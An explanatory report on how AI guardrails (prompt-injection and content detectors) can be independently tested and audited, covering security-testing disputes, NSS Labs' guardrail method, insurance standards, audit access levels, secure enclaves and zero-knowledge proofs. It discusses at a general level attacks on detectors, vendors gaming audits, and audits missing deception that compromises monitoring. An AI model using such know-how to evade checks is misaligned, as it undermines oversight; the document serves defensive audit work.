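Some rules about an agent's actions are much easier to certify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that no checkable rulebook can approve every safe plan and reject every unsafe one, but a gatekeeper can still work if it is allowed to reject some safe plans. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one. A laboratory could check whether a payment agent's guardrail holds every transfer to a new account until a person approves it. It could test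 this much as it tests encryption, because there is a correct decision for each transfer.

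## Does the market test security products well enough without a legal duty?

Security vendors often enter independent tests even though no law requires it. But they can usually skip tests they expect to do badly in, and testers sometimes keep poor results private. Buyers therefore hear more about good products than bad ones.

### Lemons, and why silence might give them away

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was the used-car market, where Americans call a bad car a lemon.

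The same thing could happen with guardrails. Suppose half the products are good, and each is worth $100,000 a year to a bank and costs its vendor $80,000 a year to supply. The other half are bad, and each is worth $40,000 and costs $20,000. A bank that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70,000. Good vendors lose money at that price, so they leave the market or lower their quality. Once banks realise that only bad products remain, the price falls to $40,000 or less. Banks and good vendors therefore miss out on deals at, say, $90,000 that would have benefited both.

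Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that buyers had no good way to check whether a computer product was secure, so they wouldn't pay extra for security, and vendors had little reason to provide it.

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made a more hopeful argument, that sellers will disclose quality without being required to. Suppose five vendors' guardrails catch 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of attacks on the same test. If nobody publishes a result, buyers assume that each product catches the average, 70%. The best vendor gains by publishing its 90%. The average among the other four is now 65%, so the vendor with 80% gains by publishing too. This continues until only the worst vendor is silent, and buyers can infer that its product is the worst. A disclosure law would be unnecessary if markets worked this way.

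The argument assumes that all five vendors report results from the same test. But guardrail vendors choose their own thresholds and test data, so the worst vendor can publish a 95% result from an easier test instead of staying silent.

Buyers must also be able to check vendors' claims, or trust someone else to punish false ones. NSS Labs, a testing firm, has alleged that few if any customers can accurately test the software that protects their computers, according to JD Supra. NSS earns its money from such tests, but it is probably right about most buyers, and guardrails aren't much easier to test.

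Finally, market pressure works only if buyers treat a vendor's silence as a bad sign. But a good vendor may stay silent for other reasons, such as the legal risk of advertising a figure or the fear of helping attackers. If enough good vendors stay silent, buyers can't use silence to identify the bad ones.

A voluntary certificate can even attract untrustworthy sellers. TRUSTe was the best-known company that let websites display a seal of trustworthiness. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School studied more than 500,000 popular sites, comparing TRUSTe's list of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked downloads for spyware and submitted email addresses to see whether spam followed. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he reported that 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy according to SiteAdvisor's data. *Adverse Selection in Online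 “Trust” Certifications* reported that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones.

Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe did little to verify what sites told it, so a site with something to hide could get the seal easily and had the most to gain from it. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor sometimes wrongly treated sites as untrustworthy. But TRUSTe also said its own programme would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which lends some support to his explanation. Edelman had a higher opinion of a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements. A badge for guardrails would need to be hard to get, because otherwise the weakest vendors would be the most eager to display it.

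### The test CrowdStrike tried to stop

The best-known dispute over independent testing involved Falcon, CrowdStrike's software for detecting attacks on laptops and other devices. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test Falcon privately. CrowdStrike complained about the work, saying, for example, that the tests treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. When NSS announced that it would include Falcon in a public comparison, CrowdStrike refused to take part and forbade NSS to use the software.

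NSS got access through a reseller instead. CrowdStrike called this a "sham transaction" and suspended the account when it found out, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017). On 10 February 2017, four days before NSS planned to present its report at a large security conference, CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS.

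The judge refused, though his opinion in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs. Inc*, from the US District Court for the District of Delaware, accepts that Falcon's detection methods were trade secrets. NSS had run a black-box test, and the judge read its report and found no trade secrets in it. CrowdStrike's private contract with NSS protected information from the private test, but he saw no sign that NSS had used any of that information. CrowdStrike's standard terms also banned "any competitive analysis", but those terms bound the company that had given NSS access, and CrowdStrike hadn't shown that NSS knew about that company's contract.

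He also thought that the public had a strong interest in information about products on sale. If the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could say so publicly, and buyers would learn how far to trust NSS. He was ruling on an emergency request without full evidence, so he didn't finally decide any of the claims. The ruling is still a useful precedent for anyone who tests a guardrail, because it supports the view that publishing a detector's error rates doesn't reveal how the detector works.

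NSS published its results the next day. Falcon scored 74.17% and received NSS's lowest rating, "caution", while three rivals scored above 99%. NSS acknowledged that the rating might have been different if Falcon had completed the test.

In May 2019 NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled, and NSS withdrew the result and apologised. It admitted that the test was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled" (Dark Reading, *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*, 2019). In 2017 the judge had described the same results as "likely true and legitimately obtained data".

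The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far NSS settled just to end the lawsuit. But NSS admitted a specific and serious fault, since a product with its defences partly off will stop fewer attacks, so CrowdStrike was probably right about the test. CrowdStrike had also argued its case publicly from the start, as the judge suggested, but for two years buyers had no good way to tell which side to believe.

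NSS had a good case that vendors shouldn't be able to block test results they dispute. CrowdStrike was partly responsible for the test being incomplete, because it cut off the account. The judge agreed with NSS that its business would be in danger if any vendor that disputed a test could block the results. Vendors would use that power against sound tests as well as bad ones.

### The fight over advance notice

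In September 2018, while the Falcon case was still going on, NSS sued three vendors (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit whose members are mostly vendors. NSS accused them of conspiring to boycott testers that vendors couldn't control.

NSS traced the plan to a meeting of vendors in San Francisco in February 2017, the month it published the Falcon result. In May 2018 AMTSO adopted a testing standard that requires testers to give vendors a test plan in advance but doesn't prescribe a test method. Three days before the adoption, a Symantec employee had told AMTSO's members that Symantec wouldn't deal with any testing company that ignored the standard. NSS also alleged that the vendors' licences banned comparative tests, so it couldn't obtain products in the ordinary way.

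NSS argued that a vendor with the test plan could tune its product to the attacks in it. AMTSO argued in the standard's foreword, quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, that opaque or unfair tests cost vendors money they could spend on research, and that testing is more likely to be fair if testers and vendors discuss the product and the method beforehand. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play testing organization" and accused it of obtaining products by fraud. NSS charged no fee for its public tests, but it sold the reports, and it sold private tests to the same vendors it rated.

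The Falcon test is a good argument for some contact between tester and vendor before testing, because CrowdStrike could have spotted the wrong settings in minutes. But a vendor can check the settings without seeing the attacks, so a tester could share its configuration of the product and keep the test items to itself.

In June 2019, the US Justice Department urged the judge not to assume that AMTSO qualified for the protection that American law gives genuine standards bodies (*Statement of Interest of the United States*, 2019). That protection exempts them from the strictest antitrust rule, under which some conduct is illegal whatever its effects. To qualify, a body must balance the interests of the groups involved, and AMTSO admitted that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department took no position on whether the boycott had happened.

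In August 2019 the judge dismissed the case but let NSS try again. NSS had offered no facts to show that ESET or AMTSO had joined a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard. NSS also hadn't properly defined the markets it said the vendors had harmed. The standard was voluntary, and NSS had ignored it. The judge therefore didn't have to decide whether advance notice ruins a test.

NSS filed an amended complaint in October, according to Symantec's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2019), and dropped the case on 3 December. NSS said AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced". AMTSO replied that the lawsuit had been "disruptive, expensive, and without merit", as SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports.

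By then NSS had changed how it treated poor results. In its 2019 comparison it hid the names of low-scoring products, under a policy its chief executive called "promote, not demote". He didn't link this to the lawsuits, but buyers could no longer learn from the report which products to avoid. NSS closed in October 2020. It blamed the pandemic, but its founder doubted this was the main cause, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions*.

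### Tests that vendors can leave

MITRE, a US nonprofit, has run a different kind of test since 2019. Each year its staff imitate real hacking groups and record what each participating product detects. Vendors take part voluntarily, and fewer have done so recently. Techzine counts 30 in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round of MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations and gave similar reasons. In *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, Selvaraj (2025) wrote that Microsoft wanted to focus its resources on its own security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted its engineers to work on "customer-focused initiatives".

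Other explanations for the vendors' withdrawal are possible. In 2024 MITRE began counting how many alerts each product raised, which penalises a product that detects everything by flagging everything, and in 2025 it added cloud systems to the test. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded that his team might have made the test too hard. He also said that a yearly forum in which vendors helped to set the test's goals had lapsed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). A CrowdStrike engineering director called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity without making anyone safer, but CrowdStrike took part in 2025 after skipping 2024.

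The vendors' complaint about cost may well be sincere. Palo Alto Networks reported that its product had detected every attack technique in the previous two rounds, so it wasn't staying out because of poor past results. But a company with a perfect score has more to lose than to gain from another test. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that vendors who boast of 100% are probably showing only part of the results, using settings that no real customer would choose, or treating the test as a contest.

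Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that buyers should have taken Palo Alto Networks' withdrawal from the test as a sign of a weak product. The company pointed to good results from two other testing companies, SE Labs and AV-Comparatives. A vendor that can choose among several tests can always have a recent good result to show, so a buyer would have to notice which test is missing.

Even a careful buyer may not be able to tell whether a product has failed a test. In May 2026, AV-Comparatives certified nine products in a test of how clearly they reported each of 14 steps in a simulated attack. "Only certified products are publicly listed", AV-Comparatives (2026) explained, and vendors that fail get private feedback. Suppose there are 40 such products on the market, 15 enter and nine pass. Buyers would see 31 products without a certificate and could not tell the six that failed from the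 25 that never entered.

Testers have a decent reason to keep bad results private. Vendors are more willing to enter a test on those terms, and those that fail can use the feedback to improve. If testers named the vendors that failed, the published results might be complete for one year, but far fewer vendors might enter the next. Because vendors can leave, a voluntary tester has to choose between having many participants and publishing full results.

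The next big test, run by SE Labs, is meant to make the tester easier to trust. SE Labs started attacking products from Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others in July 2026 and expects to publish the results in January 2027. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SE Labs will give its underlying evidence to analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester before publication. That might have caught the fault in the Falcon test, but it doesn't help with vendors that never enter.

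### The NSS Labs programme for guardrails

NSS Labs has since reopened under Vikram Phatak, who ran it at the time of the Falcon test, and guardrails are one of its new subjects. In April 2026 it released a method for testing what it calls AI Protection Systems. NSS Labs (2026) lists eight things that it will measure:

- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience under stress
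- accuracy in enforcing policies
- security of agents and their tools
- quality of logs and audit records
- speed and capacity
- compatibility with different models

This covers far more than the academic tests, most of which measured only errors in classifying messages. A deployer also needs to know whether the product slows down its chatbot and whether it produces usable logs.

Vendors don't get "full visibility into test cases in advance". That is close to the position NSS took against AMTSO, although the wording would allow vendors to see some of the cases. NSS also invited vendors and their customers to comment on the method until 15 May, so vendors can object to a bad test before it runs.

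Keysight, which makes network-testing equipment, is the programme's lead partner and helps develop and run the tests. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that in March NSS published a related white paper on how to test guardrails, with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. All three companies sell guardrails. They know the technology well, and their involvement doesn't show that the tests will favour them, but NSS should publish what each contributes, including any money.

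A more definite weakness is that NSS will test each product only on the features its vendor has publicly documented. This is fair to a small company that never promised to protect agents, but it also lets a vendor avoid a bad score by removing a weak feature from its documentation. Buyers would need to see untested areas marked as clearly as low scores. NSS doesn't plan to name a single winner, which seems sensible for products that do different jobs.

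The number of tests also sounds more impressive than it may be. NSS plans hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but variations on one attack tend to succeed or fail together. If each original attack has k variations, and ρ measures how alike their results are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then n test messages give about as much information as

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

unrelated ones. Suppose NSS makes 200 variations of each of 500 attacks, or 100,000 messages, and ρ is 0.5. They would be worth about 1,000 unrelated messages. That would still be a good test, better than most published so far, but its margin of error would be ten times what the raw count implies.

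NSS doesn't appear to have published any results as of early December 2026, seven months after it released the method, so it's too early to know which vendors will take part or whether NSS will name the products that do badly. Several vendors' contracts forbid customers to publish test results, so NSS may need those vendors' consent. If it does, the vendors with the weakest products can refuse.

### What insurers and private standards ask for

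An insurer has more reason than most buyers to care whether a security product works, because it pays when the product fails. It can also demand information as a condition of cover, even where no law requires its disclosure.

Cyber insurers already ask applicants which defences they use, and a company that answers falsely can lose its coverage. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware. Travelers alleged that the company said it required a second login step for important accounts but used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. But the insurer had asked only whether the defence existed, without asking how often it failed. A bank could truthfully say it uses a guardrail even if that guardrail misses 40% of attacks.

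Insurers could learn more from their own claims, without asking the vendor for anything. The cyber insurer Coalition reported in 2024 that customers with one type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. The firewall may not have caused all of the difference, since companies that leave it exposed may be careless in other ways. For guardrails, the number of claims will be small for some time. If 1,000 customers use one product and make ten claims in a year, and another 1,000 use a rival product and make 15, the difference could easily be due to chance.

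An insurer contracts with the deployer, so it can't directly make a guardrail vendor hand over failure data. But it could refuse to cover payment agents unless their guardrails have recent results from an independent test. Every vendor that wants those deployers as customers would then be under pressure to have its product tested, even if it would rather not.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closest to testing products well enough without a legal duty. It belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that connects certification with insurance. A company that wants a certificate for its agent has to let outsiders audit its controls and attack the agent, with new tests at least every three months. These contractual tests regularly produce failure data, on a schedule that suits products that change often.

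However, those tests measure the whole agent, so they can hide the guardrail's own miss rate. Suppose 2% of attacks on an agent succeed. The model might have refused 90% of all attacks and the guardrail caught 80% of the rest, or the model might have refused 96% and the guardrail caught only half of the rest. The certificate would look the same in both cases, but the second guardrail would be a poor choice for a bank with a weaker model. Testers could tell the cases apart by repeating the attacks with the guardrail switched off, and a large customer could make that test a condition of buying the agent.

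## How can an auditor check a guardrail without exposing the vendor's secrets?

Black-box tests can measure a guardrail's error rates, but an auditor needs more access to find out why the product fails, whether the vendor already knew about a failure, or whether customers run the version the auditor tested. Vendors can grant most of that access without letting copies leave their premises. Two technical methods also let an auditor test a detector that no outsider sees.

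### What each level of access can verify

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors limited to black-box tests miss too much. They wrote about AI systems in general, and the table applies their distinctions to guardrails.

| What the auditor sees | Claims the auditor can check | Claims the auditor can't check | Secrets at risk |
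|---|---|---|---|
| **The public interface** | Error rates at the available settings, and speed | Why errors happen, and how often they happen on customers' traffic | Almost none |
| **Raw scores and adjustable thresholds** | Error rates at every threshold | The same | Enough scores could help to train an imitation |
| **Logs and failure data, under a confidentiality agreement** | Errors on real traffic, what the vendor knew, and how fast it fixed problems | Failures that nobody recorded | Working attacks and customers' messages |
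| **Code, training data and weights, on the vendor's premises** | Hidden rules, training on public test items, and resistance to the strongest attacks | That no failures remain, or that customers run the inspected version | Everything, if copies leave |

Casper and colleagues object to black-box tests partly because there are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter and miss rare failures. They also point out that an outsider can't study a system's input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. That is true for someone who can only use a bank's chatbot, because a refusal may come from the model or the guardrail. It is much less of a problem for an auditor who has an account with the guardrail vendor and can send messages directly to the filter.

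*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives evidence about the actual system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that auditors should go beyond black-box access. The 2024 paper also says that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, but that isn't guaranteed for a hosted guardrail, because the vendor could recognise the auditor's account and quietly give it a stricter version. To catch this, an auditor can send some of the same messages through an ordinary customer's account.

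Raw scores help an auditor as they help any tester, by allowing fair comparisons between products and speeding up the search for weaknesses.

Logs and internal test results show what happened to real customers. Suppose a vendor advertises a 5% miss rate, but its own records show 30% for messages in Polish. An auditor who has read the records would know to test in Polish and not only in English, which would just confirm the 5%. Because the vendor supplies those records, the auditor should compare them with logs that customers kept.

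Customers' privacy can be a bigger obstacle to an audit than the vendor's secrecy, because some AI platforms promise that no person will read what customers send. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate a guardrail's errors under such a promise. They had a second model judge whether each of the guardrail's decisions was right, guided only by labelled public examples. They tested this on three open guardrails and 13 datasets, and the examples never came from the dataset being judged.

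For the most accurate of the three guardrails, the best judge correctly assessed 83% of decisions. Assuming that the guardrail never errs would have been right 69% of the time. The judge found 62% of the guardrail's mistakes. In a stricter test, where the judge saw only a scrambled fingerprint of each message, the gain was at most three percentage points. An auditor could use such a judge to choose which decisions to investigate, but shouldn't publish an error rate based on it, because the judge's own mistakes would distort the rate.

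With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to a message would lower its score the most, and so find attacks that guesswork would almost never reach, including strings that look like gibberish. Access to the training data lets the auditor check whether the vendor trained on public test items. The code can reveal a rule like the one in New York's DNA program that silently discarded data.

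Access to the weights also allows a kind of proof that sampling can't provide. A classifier turns each message into a set of internal numbers. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) marks out a region of those numbers that represents harmful content and checks mathematically whether the classifier flags everything in it. Every classifier it examined had gaps in the region, but a gap isn't always a usable attack, because some of its points may not match any message a person could write.

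### Keeping the material in the building

Casper and colleagues suggest that the vendor give the auditor a mock version of the model to write tests against, then run those tests on the real one. Alternatively, the auditor can work at the vendor's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Remote access needs care because some intermediate results would let someone reconstruct the model's weights.

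In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) borrow further arrangements from other industries. During merger talks, companies use "clean teams", people who may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions that could exploit them. An auditor could likewise restrict the most sensitive files to a few staff working on monitored devices. Courts use protective orders for much the same purpose.

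Brundage and colleagues also want to protect the auditor's secrets. The test environment should stop the company from watching the tests, so that it can't prepare for the next round. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion. Otherwise, a vendor with bad records would benefit from withholding them. The public can get a summary, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full report.

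Their paper is about developers of the most capable AI models, not guardrail vendors. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Weeks to a few months, with interface access to several versions and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
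| **AAL-2** | Months, with partial access to internals, incident records and staff interviews | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3** | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

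In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible within months and were unsure about the rest.

A guardrail audit should cost much less, since a specialist vendor may have only one main product. But even a tenth of the AAL-1 price would be $30,000–60,000, which is a lot for a start-up that retrains its detector every month. Guardrail buyers may find the AAL labels more useful than the full procedures. "Independently audited" could mean that the auditor searched the vendor's incident records or accepted a written statement, and buyers could tell which from a stated level.

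Brundage and colleagues also warn about "configuration drift", in which a company relaxes a filter's threshold or swaps a classifier after the audit. Guardrails are especially prone to this because customers choose their own settings.

### A sealed test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. The hardware can also sign a statement of exactly which software is running inside, a process called remote attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used both features to test a model while keeping the model and the test set secret. For a guardrail, the steps would be:

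1. The enclave starts up with published software and creates an encryption key. It sends out a signed statement with the key and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software.
2. The vendor and the auditor each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.
3. The vendor encrypts its detector so that only the enclave can open it. The auditor does the same with the test messages and the code that marks the answers.
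4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test.
5. Only a summary leaves, such as the two error rates. A signed statement ties it to the fingerprints of the detector, the code and the test set, and goes into a public log.

The vendor gives its detector to code it may not have read, so protecting its secrets depends on limiting how much information that code can output. Two error rates, each reported as a percentage to one decimal place, carry at most about 20 bits, which is far too little to reveal the detector's weights.

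Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on ordinary processors at AWS, using a language model with eight billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). At the enclave price, a test of 10,000 messages with 200 tokens each would cost $116 and take one machine almost 13 days. They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 51%. An audit of a compressed detector therefore may not show exactly how the vendor's product performs.

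Enclaves that include a GPU remove most of these problems. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a throughput loss of only 4–8% on Nvidia's H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the newer H200, where the loss shrinks as inputs get longer. If the GPU speed measured by Schnabl and colleagues fell by 8%, the 13-day test would take about three hours. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute of tests that protect both parties in this way, but so far only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

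Both sides still have to trust the hardware maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on the enclave's design and on the list of approved software fingerprints, which someone must keep up to date. *Crossroads* (2026), a paper on blockchain software, notes that researchers have broken widely used enclaves and in some cases could forge the signed statements. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. A forger would then have to break every enclave, although breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the detector.

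### Proving that a guardrail ran

A bank's customers may simply want to know whether the chatbot used its guardrail at all. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an agent inside an enclave with an open-source guardrail that handled everything going in and out. A user could ask for a signed statement tying the guardrail's code to a particular response. In their tests, the user's check caught every attempt to alter the code, the statement or the response.

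Generating a response or running the guardrail took 25–38% longer with the enclave than without it, and creating the statement took another tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01.

Jin and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. It also ran on an outside company's server, so the user had to trust that company to return the real model's verdict. The same would be true of most hosted commercial guardrails.

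The method also needs public code, because users must know which fingerprint to expect. For a closed product, an auditor could inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish the fingerprint. Users would then rely on the auditor's account of what the code does and the enclave's evidence that it ran.

### Proving a score without revealing the detector

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, and it doesn't depend on trusted hardware. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to prove a model's test score this way. A guardrail vendor would follow these steps:

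1. The vendor publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the detector's weights. Any later change to the weights would produce a different fingerprint.
2. Software translates the detector into a long list of equations that hold only if it performs every step of its calculation correctly.
3. The auditor supplies the test messages, and the vendor runs the detector on them.
4. For each message, the vendor generates a proof that the committed weights produced that verdict.
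5. The vendor combines these into one proof of the overall score, which can hide the individual verdicts.
6. Anyone can check the result in seconds.

If a customer later doubts a live decision, the vendor can prove that the same committed detector made it.

Checking is fast because of mathematical shortcuts such as the sumcheck protocol, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes. Most of a neural network's computation is adding up products. To confirm a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the checker sends the prover n random challenges, which will almost certainly expose a false total. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 challenges.

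The vendor sees the test messages in this method, which it wouldn't if the test ran in an enclave. If the vendor publishes the commitment before it sees them, it can't tune the committed version to them, but it can still tune the next version, so the auditor needs new messages for each audit.

Producing the proofs used to be very slow. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one output from a language model with only 250,000 parameters. Later systems handle far larger models. The table compares zkLLM, from 2024, with two systems from 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one of these and describes the other, Anthropic's FlashProve. Each ran on a single GPU, though not the same type.

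| System | Size of model | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **zkLLM** | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Yes |
| **Sable** | 32 billion | 44 | No |
| **FlashProve** | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41–50 times as long as running the model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models better. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that a FlashProve proof takes 71–93 times as long as a normal server needs to read the same text.

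That is practical for an audit. By default, FlashProve checks one output token for each window of 1,024 tokens, which would suit a detector that answers "safe" or "unsafe". Even if every message filled a whole window, proving 10,000 verdicts would take about 26 hours on one GPU. Most detectors are also much smaller than the model in that test.

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) is more pessimistic. It found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and it rated the method as still needing research because of the overhead. That rating is fair for proving every live response but too harsh for audits, where the vendor has to prove only the test results, once per version.

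A harder problem is that these systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which isn't quite the version most companies run. Sable's version chooses a different next token from the original at 14% of positions, and FlashProve's does so at 7–9%. A vendor could solve this by selling the whole-number version.

Song's own system checks random samples of the original calculation instead. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work and still pass. Its first version also leaves out external classifiers, so a proof about a chatbot's answer wouldn't show that a separate guardrail had screened that answer.

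### What neither method can show

An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can establish that a particular detector got a certain score on a specific test set, but not that the test set was any good. South and colleagues concede that such evidence is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, a Polish bank would learn almost nothing from a valid proof of a 99% detection rate if the test set consisted of carelessly labeled, two-year-old English jailbreaks.

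A vendor could also run many tests and publish only the best result. Suppose a detector really misses 10% of attacks, and the vendor tries it on 20 sets of 200 attacks each. The best result would probably show a miss rate of about 6% by luck alone. An auditor can prevent this by posting each test set's fingerprint in a public log before the test, so that a missing result is obvious.

Much therefore depends on whether the person who designs the test wants to find failures.

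### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor whose next contract depends on the vendor has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment with 473 factories and published it in 2013.

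About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

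The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. Pollution auditors also follow a standard method, whereas a guardrail auditor needs skill to invent new attacks. Random assignment could send a vendor an auditor who lacks that skill, so a scheme would need to admit only qualified auditors.

Repeat checks should work even better for guardrails than for factories. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but a second auditor can run the same messages through the same version of a detector and expect nearly the same verdicts, as long as the vendor keeps that version available.

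Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Auditor independence will also be an issue when Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin in 2028.

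### The minimum audit file for one version

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is a useful starting point for deciding what an auditor should record. It lists signed and numbered versions, a description of what changed, tests with hostile inputs, and retests after each fix. It covers model developers and focuses mostly on whether a company has the right procedures, so a guardrail file also needs numerical test results. The example below is for an imaginary product.

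| Entry | What the file records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Version** | Number, release date and fingerprint of the detector | Version 4.2, released 3 March |
| **Changes** | Differences from the last audited version | Retrained on email attacks, one rule removed |
| **Settings** | The threshold behind each named setting, and the default | Strict 0.60, normal 0.85 (default) |
| **Test set** | Fingerprint, age, languages, sources and labelling method | 2,000 new attacks and 5,000 harmless messages in English and Polish, unseen by the vendor |
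| **Results** | Misses and false alarms at each setting, by language and type of attack | Normal setting: 200 attacks missed, 10 harmless messages flagged |
| **Live attacks** | The testers' time and access, and what got through | Two testers, 20 hours each with scores visible, three reusable bypasses |
| **Known weaknesses** | When the vendor learned of each one, and what customers can do | Misses encoded text, so decode it before screening |
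| **Repairs** | Problems from earlier audits, with new test results | Miss rate in Polish down from 30% to 14% |
| **Access** | What the auditor saw, took on trust or asked for and didn't get | Scores and incident records seen, request for training data refused |
| **Independence** | Who chose and paid the auditor, and any other business with the vendor | Assigned at random, paid from a common fund |
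| **Expiry** | Events that end the audit's validity | Next retraining, or six months |

The file should give counts as well as percentages, because they let readers work out the uncertainty. If a detector misses a share m of n attacks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n).

A guardrail that misses 200 of 2,000 test attacks has a miss rate of 10%, give or take 1.3 percentage points. If a deployer's traffic resembles the test set and includes 500 hostile requests out of 100,000 a day, the deployer could expect this version to catch about 450 attacks and raise about 199 false alarms daily.

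The test messages and working bypasses belong in a sealed part of the file, which the auditor keeps. The fingerprint in the open part lets a second auditor confirm later that nobody has changed them.
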